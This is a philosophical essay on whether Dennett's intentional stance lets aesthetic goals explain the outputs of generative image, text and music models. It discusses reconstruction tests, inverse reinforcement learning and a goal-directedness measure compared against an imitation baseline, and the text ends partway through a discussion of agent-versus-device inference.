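# The Intentional Stance and Generative Models: Whether Aesthetic Goals Explain What They Make, and What Would Count as Evidence

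## The intentional stance and how generative models work

The intentional stance is a way of explaining and predicting what a system does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the term in 1971 and applied it to people, animals and machines. People now apply it to generative models, which are computer models that learn from examples and produce new images, text or music of the same kind. Saying that an image generator "likes" golden light, or "was going for" a melancholy mood, attributes an aesthetic goal to it, meaning the goal of giving its output some artistic or visual quality. Such a remark may explain something about the picture, or it may only redescribe it. Telling which requires knowing what counts as a good attribution under the stance, and roughly how the models work.

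### One chess computer, three stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance, which means working out the machine's exact physical state and using the laws of nature to trace the energy through its circuits until a move comes out. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables to do it in practice. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, for example to predict that a computer standing in flood water will not play.

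An opponent who takes the design stance ignores the hardware and reasons from the program, assuming that everything works as its makers intended. Most people predict an alarm clock this way, without knowing or caring whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. The opponent is then left with the intentional stance, which means working out the best move for a player who wants checkmate and knows where the pieces stand, and expecting that move.

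One person can take all three stances toward the same machine, as its opponent, its redesigner and its repairman, without contradiction. Choosing a stance also doesn't commit anyone to a view of what the machine is like inside, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this caution for current systems.

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) broke the procedure into steps in *True Believers*. The predictor first decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and finally predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. Because the beliefs are those the object ought to have, the predictor assigns them by a rule instead of searching the object for them. The rule is to credit the object with every truth that is relevant to its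 interests and that its experience has made available to it. For people, the default desires are familiar ones such as survival, food and comfort, and any stranger desire needs a special explanation.

The intentional stance usually gives coarse predictions. In a typical chess position, an observer can rarely use it to predict the exact move, but may be able to narrow a long list of legal moves to about half a dozen. The observer can't predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but may well predict which side the politician will take. The same standard is fair for art. It would be enough if an observer could use an aesthetic goal to predict, before the picture appeared, that its colours would be muted, even without being able to predict its pixels.

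### The lectern and the dots

As described so far, the intentional stance also works on inanimate objects. Dennett used the example of the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent in that position would stay put, and the lectern does. The prediction is correct but useless, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move and Dennett had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) make the same distinction in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, where they write that beliefs and desires explain what people do but not what apples do.

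A lectern does not count as an intentional system because attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) takes a related principle of parsimony from Dennett. We should adopt the intentional stance only where it gives predictions that the other stances cannot feasibly give, and attribute content no more specific than those predictions need. A thermostat has no concept of rooms or boilers, so we can credit it with at most a belief that something is too something. By that standard, an image model that reliably produces muted colours has at most a goal about muted colours. Attributing a goal of melancholy to it would require outputs that a goal about muted colours does not predict, such as empty chairs and turned backs even where the palette is bright.

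Much everyday talk about what machines think or like isn't meant to explain what they do. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives the example of a phone that "thinks" its owner is in the car park, and calls such phrases harmless shorthand because nobody then asks the device to try harder. "It likes golden light", said of an image model, can be shorthand too, but not when someone offers it as the reason a picture looks as it does.

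An obvious objection to justifying the intentional stance by its predictive power is that the stance seems useful only because the predictor is ignorant. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who knew physics so well that they could forecast the stock market particle by particle, without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone. Dennett replied that they would still miss a real pattern if they didn't see that indefinitely many different movements of fingers and vocal cords count as ordering 500 shares of General Motors, and that the market carries on in the same way whichever of them occurs.

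*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) turned that reply into a criterion. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone has found that description. Dennett's example is a grid of ten rows of ninety dots, each black or white. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the grid shows five black bars with a few stray dots, sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of the exceptions takes fewer bits. As the noise grows, so does the list of exceptions, until the description is no shorter than the full list of dots. The intentional stance can save an enormous amount of calculation. Dennett imagines a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. An observer who realises that the grid is playing chess can guess the next move in his head, instead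 of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps.

This criterion can support more than one aesthetic goal for the same model. Two people may find different patterns in the same data, one simple but full of errors, the other complicated but more accurate, and both may win money betting on what comes next. Dennett allows that there may be no grounds for calling one of them right. Similarly, "it aims at prettiness" and "it aims at whatever its human raters preferred" could both shorten the description of a model's pictures. Fit alone is therefore weak evidence for a goal-based explanation (one that explains an output by a goal of the system that made it). The explanation has to do better than a stated alternative, and the design stance always provides one.

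### How a generative model produces an output

Guo and colleagues describe generative modelling in probabilistic terms in their long study of machine art, which appeared first as *Pathway to Future Symbiotic Creativity* (2022) and then as *Building Platform Technologies for Symbiotic Creativity in Hong Kong* (2023). The method assumes that the training examples come from an unknown probability distribution, in which some arrangements of pixels are common and others extremely rare. The model learns to approximate this distribution, and the program then draws samples from it.

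A language model does this one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the prompt and all the text so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

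Whoever runs the program can use a setting called temperature to sharpen or flatten the probabilities before each draw. At a low temperature the program nearly always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes the text more unusual. The same prompt can therefore produce a different poem each time, and part of what looks like daring in a poem may come from the temperature an engineer chose. Much machine-made music is generated in the same way. Guo and colleagues explain that people who build such systems represent notes as a sequence of symbols for pitch, timing, loudness and instrument, so that they can apply the methods they use for text.

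Many image generators are diffusion models, which work on the whole picture at once. In training, the program takes a picture x₀ and mixes in random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases, so that at the last step almost nothing but noise remains. The network sees the noisy picture, the step number and the caption c, and learns to estimate the noise, its error being the average squared difference between the estimate and the true ε. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, asks the network for an estimate, removes part of the estimated noise, and repeats this, often some dozens of times. Early steps settle the broad layout and later ones the detail. The prompt takes the place of the caption at every step. Commonly the program also computes an estimate without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between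 the two:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

A larger w gives pictures that follow the prompt more closely and vary less from run to run. People choose the value of w, as they do with temperature.

Nothing in either loop refers to beauty, and striking features of the output can result from the loop and its training alone. An older kind of image model, the variational autoencoder, compresses pictures into short codes and rebuilds pictures from points among those codes. Its images tend to be blurry, and a gallery visitor might take the blur for a style. Guo and colleagues trace it to the training objective, which is to approximate the overall distribution of the data. This design-stance explanation is a good one because it covers a blurred car as well as a blurred portrait. Engineers could also use it to reduce the blur, for instance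 by adding a comparison of real and generated images to the training.

The design stance stops being useful sooner with language models. Frankish points out that it lets us predict that a chatbot will reply appropriately, but not what it will say. When he tested ChatGPT 3.5, it told him that Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. Anyone who credits the system with that belief will expect it to deny that Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, and it did. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) makes this idea measurable. If a model acts as though it holds a belief, a single number for the strength of that belief should be enough to reconstruct its answers to many separate questions reasonably accurately. This is very similar to Dennett's example of the dots. The study found that the probabilities a model states measure that number relatively well, especially for highly capable models.

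*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a 2024 forum post written in Dennett's memory, argues from such successes that the stance is the best available tool for language models, because developers leave training to find the solution rather than programming it themselves. One commenter replied that the stance fails exactly when models fabricate answers. This objection limits the claim but does not refute it, because people are not perfectly predictable either. The post's account of goals seems weaker. It proposes that a language model's goal, in a broad sense, is to model text. But this only renames the training objective and, much like the lectern's wish to stay where it is, predicts nothing that the design stance had not already predicted.

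When predicting what a system believes about Balzac, we can also use the facts about Balzac to work out what it ought to believe. Aesthetic goals are different because no comparable fact settles what an image generator ought to want a lighthouse to look like.

### What would hold the goal

"The model" can mean several things. Frankish asks in a footnote whether the agent is the abstract type, such as GPT-4, a copy of it running on a server, or a short-lived activation in a single chat. He settles on the running copy because abstract types have no causal power of their own. For images and music, it matters at least as much which parts of the whole system count as the model. Suppose someone types "a lighthouse at dusk" and gets back a picture with golden light and towering clouds.

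If a base model, which is trained only to match its data, produces a picture of a lighthouse at dusk in golden light, the simplest explanation is that photographs of lighthouses at dusk tend to look like that. Developers train a tuned model further so that it more often produces images that people or a scoring program rate highly. Golden light may then appear more often than we would expect from the data alone, and attributing an aesthetic goal to the model could help explain the excess.

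Most people, though, use either of these only through a product, which may add hidden instructions and rewrite the request before the model receives it. If the product adds "cinematic lighting" to the prompt, the glow comes from words the user never saw. Without them, the same model might have produced a grey evening.

Some systems also revise their own drafts. Such a system makes several lighthouses, assesses them, and keeps or reworks one. Guo and colleagues, adapting a hierarchy by the computational-creativity researcher Simon Colton, call a system "appreciative" if it can judge the quality of its output by some encoded measure. They reserve "artistic" for one that invents its own measure and uses it to filter and rank what it makes. Systems that select among drafts are useful to an observer because they leave rejected drafts behind. A grey lighthouse rejected in favour of a golden one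 is better evidence of a preference for gold than any number of golden lighthouses made without alternatives.

Dennett remarks that language lets us express desires as specific as a two-egg mushroom omelette with a half bottle of white Burgundy, which no one could otherwise have guessed. A prompt can likewise express a specific desire for a picture, and that desire belongs to the person who typed it. The model's builders have purposes too. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler argues that a language model's outputs can have meaning and truth-value even though its uses of names do not connect to chains of human communication. He appeals to "design intention" in his subtitle, which would put the intention with the makers.

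An attribution can therefore be true of one of these candidates and false of another. For example, "the generator aims at drama" may stop being true of a product when somebody edits its hidden instructions, even though the model has not changed.

### Authorship and the contrast with AlphaGo

The question matters in practice for deciding who authored a work. The *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, which its makers produced by training a generative network on 15,000 portraits from six centuries, sold for $432,000. Guo and colleagues consider whether its author is the program, its user or its programmer. The program is the nearest cause of the image, and neither the user nor the programmer has much control over the result. But causing an image hardly seems enough for authorship. On a prominent view in philosophy, an author must have intended the work.

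There are two reasons to hold that view. We use authorship to decide whom to praise or blame for a work's content and quality, and we use it to interpret the work, since interpretation is at least partly working out what the author meant. If nobody and nothing had any intention about the golden light, a critic who asks what the light means has no author's meaning to find. Other philosophers reject the requirement. Some hold that the author is a figure the audience imagines, and others that authorship is a social convention. On either view, the lighthouse could have an author without anyone settling what the generator intended.

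Those who do require an intention can turn to Dennett's theory, which lets sufficiently predictable machines have intentions. Guo and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a very high level. Even a move that astonishes human players makes sense if we attribute to AlphaGo a "belief" that the move offers the best chance of winning and a "desire" to win. We can also attribute smaller intentions to it, such as creating a ko threat, a forcing move that players use in fights over repeated captures.

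Guo and colleagues think the intentional stance is difficult to extend to art. It is usually unclear what aesthetic objectives an art generator has and what artistic moves are open to it. Without knowing these, an audience cannot begin to attribute intentions to it, and the opacity of deep networks makes the problem worse.

The point about moves seems right for diffusion models but less so elsewhere. The rules of Go list the legal moves, but a denoising step slightly changes all the pixels in an image, and no step amounts to choosing a low horizon. In a poem or a piece of symbolic music, however, the steps are words and notes (or fragments of them), which poets and composers do choose. These cases differ from Go mainly in lacking a goal.

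The lack of a known goal is the more serious problem. Go has a result that everyone can check, and an observer can tell a player who wants to win by any margin from one who wants to win by fifty points, because they will sometimes make different moves. A finished picture will always score well on *some* quality. An observer who chooses that quality after seeing the picture, and calls it the generator's goal, explains no more than Dennett did when he attributed to a lectern the desire to stay where it is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a related problem with language models. We can infer what a dog believes about unattended food because we are confident that it wants the food. With a language model, we are uncertain about both the beliefs and the goals, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

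*The expressive stance* (Linson, 2013) argues that Dennett's notion of rationality misses the kind of meaning found in artistic expression, so Linson would not expect a known goal to be enough to account for it. He says this meaning rests on shared experience, as when Charlie Parker's improvisations came out of the life he had lived, and he proposes a separate "expressive stance" for it. People still take the intentional stance easily in music. Several musicians who played with an improvising machine Linson had built called it "he" or "she", though they knew what it was. Linson may be right about what listeners value in Parker, but an aesthetic goal could still predict a machine's next phrase. His argument is about whether the phrase expresses anything, and it leaves open whether a goal explains the phrase's shape.

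Guo and colleagues want to supply what the art generator lacks. They would treat making a work as a sequence of decisions, with a defined space of artistic options and a network that evaluates the results. They would then test whether a series of such choices can reproduce a given output.

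## Reconstructing a work as a series of aesthetic choices

In *Building Platform Technologies for Symbiotic Creativity in Hong Kong*, Guo and colleagues propose a test that tries to reconstruct a finished work as a series of choices among artistic options, which could be, for instance, the layouts and palettes a picture can have. An evaluation network scores outputs for beauty, quality or human preference, and a high score is the goal, as winning is in Go. The work passes if a series of choices leads to it, or to something very like it, and the choices add to the score. Guo and colleagues think finding such a series would be "compelling evidence" that the generator is an intentional system.

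### A lighthouse in three choices

Suppose the list for a small picture of a lighthouse at dusk contains only three choices: composition (tower in the centre or to one side), palette (grey or gold) and contrast (soft or strong). These allow eight pictures. The scores below are illustrative, but a real scorer could easily produce similar ones.

| | Soft contrast | Strong contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Tower in the centre, grey | 0.30 | 0.25 |
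| Tower to one side, grey | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Tower in the centre, gold | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Tower to one side, gold | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Suppose the generator has produced the picture that scores 0.70. The reconstruction starts from the plainest picture, which scores 0.30. Moving the tower to one side raises the score to 0.42, changing the palette to gold raises it to 0.61, and strengthening the contrast raises it to 0.70. Every choice raises the score, so the picture passes. An observer can explain the picture by saying that the generator made each choice because it improved the picture.

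But most of the other pictures would have passed too. Steps that each raise the score lead to five of the seven pictures other than the starting one. One of the five is the soft grey picture with the tower to one side, which at 0.42 is far from the best available. Only the 0.70 picture would pass a stricter rule that required the generator to take the best choice at every step and to stop only when nothing could raise the score further.

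The order of the choices also matters. Strengthening the contrast first would lower the score from 0.30 to 0.25, so a generator that began that way would fail the test even though it ended with the best picture of the eight.

### Programs that can paint anything

Painting programs have for years passed a version of this test on pictures that no artist made. Huang, Heng and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Paint With Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to copy any given image in brush strokes. At each step the program receives the canvas, the target image and the step number, and it puts out thirteen numbers for each stroke, which fix its position and curve, its colour, and its thickness and transparency at both ends. The reward for a step is

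rₜ = Lₜ − Lₜ₊₁

where Lₜ measures how different the canvas is from the target before the step, and Lₜ₊₁ how different it is afterwards. A second network supplies this measure, having learned to tell a painting paired with its target from two copies of the target. The set-up therefore already has a sequence of decisions, a space of options and a trained evaluation network, and every step that brings the canvas closer to the target adds value.

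Huang and colleagues tested the painting program on images they had kept out of its training. It used 5 strokes for a handwritten digit, 40 for a photographed house number, 200 for a celebrity's face and 400 for photographs of all kinds of things. They report that it copied the digits and house numbers perfectly and lost some detail in the rest. It learned without any recordings of people painting, and it could also build recognisable faces out of triangles or circles. These reconstructions are evidence of what the program can do, but not of how the original images were made. Reconstructing a photographed house number in strokes gives no reason to think the camera was trying to make it beautiful.

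Guo and colleagues could fairly answer that their scorer would measure beauty, whereas this one measures resemblance. That difference makes the test harder to pass, though perhaps not by much. Most scorers will probably score a half-covered canvas poorly, so the score will tend to rise as any reasonable picture takes shape. A program could also search the many ways to break a picture into strokes for one that raises the score steadily.

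The test may also be too strict. *Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning* (Ganin, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) introduced SPIRAL, a program that controls a simulated brush and finds strokes for digits, faces and characters from 50 alphabets. It gets no reward until the last step, when a network scores the finished picture. *Unsupervised Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL* (2019) explains that this leaves the program free to learn sequences that are not greedy, in which a stroke can make the picture worse for the moment if it helps later, though long sequences become hard to learn from a single score at the end. Painters do something similar when they cover a canvas in dull brown before adding colour. But if the test has to allow for this, only the score of the finished picture counts, and the series of choices adds no evidence of its own.

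### Whether the generator made those choices

In the lighthouse example, three of the six possible orders of choice pass, and the generator may not have followed any of them. *ProcessPainter* (2024) says that denoising in diffusion models differs substantially from how artists paint, and it presents a separate model trained on painting sequences to produce a plausible process.

Most of this research aims only to produce a plausible process. *Painting Many Pasts* (2020) set out to show how an artist *might* have painted a picture, and human judges often could not tell its videos from genuine time-lapse recordings. The order of the strokes can come entirely from the researchers. When Ganin and colleagues wanted SPIRAL to draw a digit in one continuous motion, they added a small penalty for starting each new sequence of strokes. In *AnimatePainter*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2025) generated their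 training videos without any recordings of real painting, using rules such as painting distant things before near ones and outlines before details. The far-to-near order in such a video therefore comes from the rule and is not evidence that an artist worked that way.

Pobitzer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Loomis Painter*, did use recordings. They collected 737 videos of people drawing and painting, reversed them, and trained a video model to take a finished picture back to a blank canvas. Played backwards, its output looks like somebody painting the picture. Seventeen artists, art students and teachers rated the results for overall realism on a scale of 1 to 5, giving them an average of 3.7, compared with 4.3 for real recordings. But the program can also start from a photograph or a synthesized image and show it emerging as a pencil sketch, beginning with the circles and dividing lines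 that art teachers use for drawing heads, even though no one ever sketched it. A convincing sequence therefore cannot be evidence that anyone made the choices it shows.

Good reconstructions of real paintings may not depend on knowing the order very well either. *Painting Change Map as guidance for generating painting processes* (2026) tested a network under ideal conditions, using guidance taken from the real recordings. Maps of where the canvas changed over time, used alone, gave worse results than plain outlines. The paper attributes this partly to the camera or canvas moving during filming, and partly to the fact that the network already has the finished painting and outlines help it align that painting with the earlier stages.

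A defender of the test could reply that none of this matters, because taking the intentional stance doesn't commit anyone to a view of what happens inside the model. Guo and colleagues require only that the choices reconstruct or mimic the output.

That answers part of the objection, but the lighthouse still differs from AlphaGo's games. AlphaGo made its moves in an order that anyone can look up, so an observer who explains them supplies only the reasons. An observer who reconstructs the lighthouse as a series of aesthetic choices supplies the choices as well as the reasons for them.

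Poems are a better case, because whoever runs a language model can save each word it produced and the probability of every word it might have produced instead. With that record, nobody needs to reconstruct the choices.

### Many goals for the same behaviour

Even a true record of choices leaves the goal open. Researchers call the attempt to work out what an agent wants from what it does inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split the agent into two parts. A reward function R gives a number for how much the agent wants each action in each situation. A planner p turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the agent's skill and all of its mistakes. If π is the rule that gives the agent's action in every situation, a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour when

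p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function. They prove this in one line by choosing a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is.

A generator that always chooses golden light may want nothing and do so by rote. It may be perfectly rational and want exactly the pictures it makes, just as a lectern could be said to want to stay where it is. Or it may be perfectly irrational and always choose what it likes least. More sensible explanations also have opposites that fit the pictures equally well. If the generator could be aiming at beauty with fair success, it could equally be aiming at ugliness and systematically failing.

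Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these contrived alternatives. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. By that measure the three contrived explanations are among the simplest, because a short piece of code can build each of them from the behaviour itself. Reversing a sensible explanation adds little more than two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the contrived ones, since it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Watching the agent at more tasks need not help either. They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these.

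Dennett's procedure starts by assuming that the object is rational. This is reasonable for AlphaGo but riskier for art generators, as the blurry pictures of variational autoencoders show. We could explain the blur by assuming either that the model is skilled and aims at blur, or that it aims at sharpness and lacks skill.

With machines, at least, people can often look up how the choices are made. If a program makes twenty drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, the planner is known and only the scorer needs explaining. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out, for the most common models of how behaviour follows from reward, how much about the reward function remains ambiguous and how far an agent can depart from the model before the inference goes wrong. Even when the planner is known, several reward functions will typically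 fit the behaviour, though others can be ruled out.

### Whose taste the scorer measures

Guo and colleagues plan to learn aesthetic values by a generalised form of inverse reinforcement learning. In their "machine artist model", a generator makes a work and a human artist comments on such things as its colour, layout, melody or rhythm. The program turns the comments into vectors that steer the next attempt. Training alternates between two phases. In one, the reward function stays fixed while the networks that encode and produce works adjust. For each medium, such as text or images, they try to increase

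S(X, X′, R) = X · X′ + λe⁻ᴿ‖θ‖

where X is the input, X′ the output, θ the networks' parameters and λ a weight between 0 and 1. The first term is larger when the output resembles the input. The other term shrinks as the artist's rating R rises, and is meant to bring in more variation when the artist is dissatisfied. In the other phase the generator stays fixed, and the program fits the reward function to the record of outputs and comments.

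This arrangement is an awkward fit for the test. Guo and colleagues map their model onto the standard terms of inverse reinforcement learning by treating the artist's comments as the actions and the generator as part of the artist's environment, so the method recovers what the artist wants. They accept something close to this, since they assume that the artist's judgement is optimal and expect the upper limit of the machine's taste to converge to the artist's, though they hope that randomness will sometimes take it further. They also list the ambiguity of reward learning among the problems they have not solved.

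If one scorer learned from an artist who loves drama and another from an artist who loves restraint, the same golden lighthouse could pass the first scorer's test and fail the second's, even with the generator unchanged. *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018) describes a hypothetical system, the "Intent Machine", that plainly depends on other people in this way. Crowdworkers turn its ideas into images, rate the results and discard all but the best, while the system's preferences change as more data come in. The essay predicts that most people would call the system's builder the real artist.

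Still, a preference learned from someone else can be a real preference. A student who has absorbed a teacher's taste keeps acting on it after the teacher has left. The test for a generator is whether the scorer guides what it makes. In the machine artist model it does, because the learned reward function is used to train the generator. If an observer trains a scorer afterwards and uses it only to judge finished pictures, a high score is evidence that the raters would like the picture, but not that the generator was aiming at anything.

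### Predicting pictures that do not exist yet

A better test would fix the options, the scorer and the assumed level of skill in advance, and then use them to predict works that nobody has seen. This would make Armstrong and Mindermann's contrived explanations much less of a problem. An observer can't predict the next picture by saying that a generator wants exactly the pictures it makes, because the observer would already need to know what those pictures are. But the explanation that a generator aims at ugliness and fails would still pass the test. It predicts the same pictures as the explanation that the generator aims at beauty and succeeds, so only the assumption of rationality excludes it.

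Varying the available options gives the predictions more ways to fail. In the table, strong contrast scores higher than soft contrast when the light is gold (0.70 against 0.61, with the tower to one side) but lower when the light is grey (0.38 against 0.42). If the observer rules out gold light by asking for a lighthouse in fog, a generator that aims at a high score should switch to soft contrast, while one that merely has a habit of using strong contrast should keep it.

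Even if the generator made the switch, imitation could explain it. Fog softens the contrast in real photographs, so a model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would switch too. A goal-based explanation has to predict the generator's output measurably better than this imitation baseline does. The observer therefore needs subjects for which the two predictions differ, such as fishing boats that photographers nearly always shoot in flat grey light and that the scorer rates higher in gold light. If the generator shows the boats in grey light, the imitation baseline has predicted its output better than the goal has.

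## Measuring how well an aesthetic goal predicts the output

To find out whether a goal predicts a generator's pictures better than imitation does, an observer has to score both predictions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to do this, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It starts from Dennett's test of whether a goal helps us predict what a system does, and measures how much the goal helps.

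### The mouse and the cheese

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and the mouse sees where it is before moving one way or the other. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Saying that the mouse wants the cheese doesn't by itself predict 80%, because it leaves out how good the mouse is at getting what it wants.

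MacDermott and colleagues deal with this by considering every level of success. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and for each level of success they take the most random policy that reaches it. This keeps everything except the goal out of the prediction. A mouse could also average 80% by always finding the cheese on the left and finding it 60% of the time on the right, but that would be a habit as well as a goal. For a single choice, the most random policies all have the same form:

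pᵦ(d | s) = exp(β · u(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · u(d′, s))

Here s is the situation, d the option chosen and u(d, s) how much that option is worth under the goal. The sum runs over all the options d′. The number β sets how reliably the choices follow the goal. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain. The score is then

goal-directedness = max over β of the average of [log pᵦ(d | s) − log(1/n)]

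where the average is over the choices the system really makes and n is the number of options. The second term is the prediction of someone who guesses uniformly. If the system makes several decisions, one adds up the terms. The logarithms are natural ones, so the unit is the nat.

For the mouse, MacDermott and colleagues count reaching the cheese as +1 and missing it as −1. The best-fitting policy goes to the cheese 80% of the time, as the mouse does. It gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for uniform guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Each move by the mouse that always reaches the cheese doubles the odds in favour of the goal-directed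 policy, so ten moves multiply them by about a thousand.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. To correct for this, MacDermott and colleagues mention making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random. A generator that reliably made the pictures a scorer rated lowest would then get a negative score for that scorer. But this still assumes the generator is rational, since the same pictures could come from one that aims at beauty and fails.

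Fitting β is useful for art because scorers may rate pictures on different scales, such as 0 to 1 or 1 to 10. If we fixed β at 1, doubling the value of the cheese would improve the prediction for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018. When we fit β, multiplying the ratings or adding a constant to them doesn't change the prediction.

### Four palettes

Suppose a generator paints lighthouses in one of four palettes, gold, rust, grey or blue, and a scorer gives gold 1 and the others 0. The generator picks gold 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. The most random policy that picks gold 70% of the time makes exactly the same choices, so the gain over uniform guessing is

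0.7 × log(0.70 / 0.25) + 0.3 × log(0.10 / 0.25) = 0.446 nats

The maximum score with four palettes is log 4, or 1.386 nats. Twenty pictures at 0.446 nats each would typically favour the goal over random choice by about 7,500 to 1. A scorer that rated grey highest would get only 0.07 nats for the same generator. The correction for doing worse than random would change this to −0.07, because the generator picks grey less often than chance would.

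A goal that is easy to satisfy gets a low score even when the system always satisfies it. MacDermott and colleagues showed this in a grid of four rows and ten columns. An agent had to get from one top corner to the other without stepping onto a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushed it an extra square upwards. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, a perfect agent's score for that goal fell, because more policies would have done well.

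The same happens with palettes. If a scorer rates gold, rust and grey equally, a generator that never uses blue satisfies it every time but scores only 0.288. Vague remarks such as "it wants its pictures to look nice" have this problem too, since most of what a competent generator could make would look nice to somebody.

When MacDermott and colleagues don't know the goal, they take the highest score over a class of possible goals. In the grid, this score stayed high as the task became easier, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a goal of reaching just those squares predicted its behavior well. But they warn that if the class is broad enough, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for a goal about its own actions. They say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would therefore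 tell us little.

This warning matters a great deal for art because a generator's choice of gold is also the gold in the picture, whereas a mouse's move is separate from the cheese. An observer who is free to pick any scorer can give full marks to any generator that always uses one palette, just as the lectern can get full marks for staying where it is. The scorer must therefore be fixed in advance and based on something other than the pictures being scored, such as people's ratings of other pictures.

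### Imitation as the rival

Uniform guessing is a reasonable baseline for the mouse, because a mouse with no interest in cheese has no reason to end up beside it 80% of the time. But an image generator trained on photographs will tend to reproduce their colours, so a score over uniform guessing will partly measure the photographers' taste.

We can fix this by putting the imitation baseline in place of uniform guessing. This is an extension of the measure, introduced here for generative models, which MacDermott and colleagues neither proposed nor tested. Let p₀(d | s) be the frequency of option d among the training pictures that fit prompt s. Then

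qᵦ(d | s) = p₀(d | s) · exp(β · u(d, s)) / Z(s)

gain over imitation = max over β of the average of [log qᵦ(d | s) − log p₀(d | s)]

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy qᵦ starts from the training frequencies and shifts them towards whatever the scorer rates highly. If the training frequencies are all equal, the original measure comes back.

Suppose 70% of the training pictures are gold and each other palette accounts for 10%. The generator still scores 0.446 over uniform guessing, but its gain over imitation is zero. If the training pictures are 40% gold and 20% each of the others, the gain is

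0.7 × log(0.70 / 0.40) + 0.3 × log(0.10 / 0.20) = 0.184 nats

After twenty pictures, the odds in favour of the goal would typically be about 40 to 1, rather than the 7,500 to 1 from the comparison with chance.

Reward tuning is further training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model's probabilities. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the ideal result of training with this penalty is the starting model's probability for each output, multiplied by the exponential of that output's reward and rescaled, which has the same form as qᵦ. If reward tuning has given a generator an aesthetic goal, we should therefore expect this kind of change in its output.

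A gain of zero doesn't show that the generator has no taste for gold. Photographers presumably took so many golden pictures because they liked them, and a generator could have picked up that taste along with the colours. But if imitation already predicts the 70%, attributing the taste to the generator doesn't improve the prediction. Imitation and a taste for gold lead to different predictions for fishing boats, which photographers seldom shoot in gold light. If only 10% of the boat photographs are gold and each of the other three palettes accounts for 30%, but the generator still chooses gold 70% of the time, attributing the taste gains 1.03 nats over imitation.

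Temperature complicates the comparison. Suppose the generator is a language model that names a palette with a single token, and it has learned the 40/20/20/20 split exactly. At a temperature of about 0.36, it will name gold 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. It would then gain 0.184 nats over its training data without any goal beyond imitation, because a low temperature makes the most common option even more common. A fairer baseline is the base model run at the same temperature (and, for a diffusion model, with the same strength of prompt guidance). The fishing boats also help here, because a low temperature would make gold boats rarer than they are in the photographs, while a taste for gold should make them more common.

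If a company publishes neither its training data nor its base model, an outsider has to estimate the baseline p₀ from some other collection of photographs, and a small gain could easily come from error in that estimate.

### Agents and devices

There is a precedent for comparing a goal with something stronger than chance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe the same system in two ways. As a device, it follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs. As an agent, it tries to achieve something. They begin with even odds between the two descriptions and update them by Bayes' rule:

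P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

M(agent) is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the allowed goals, and M(device) is its probability averaged over all the rules.

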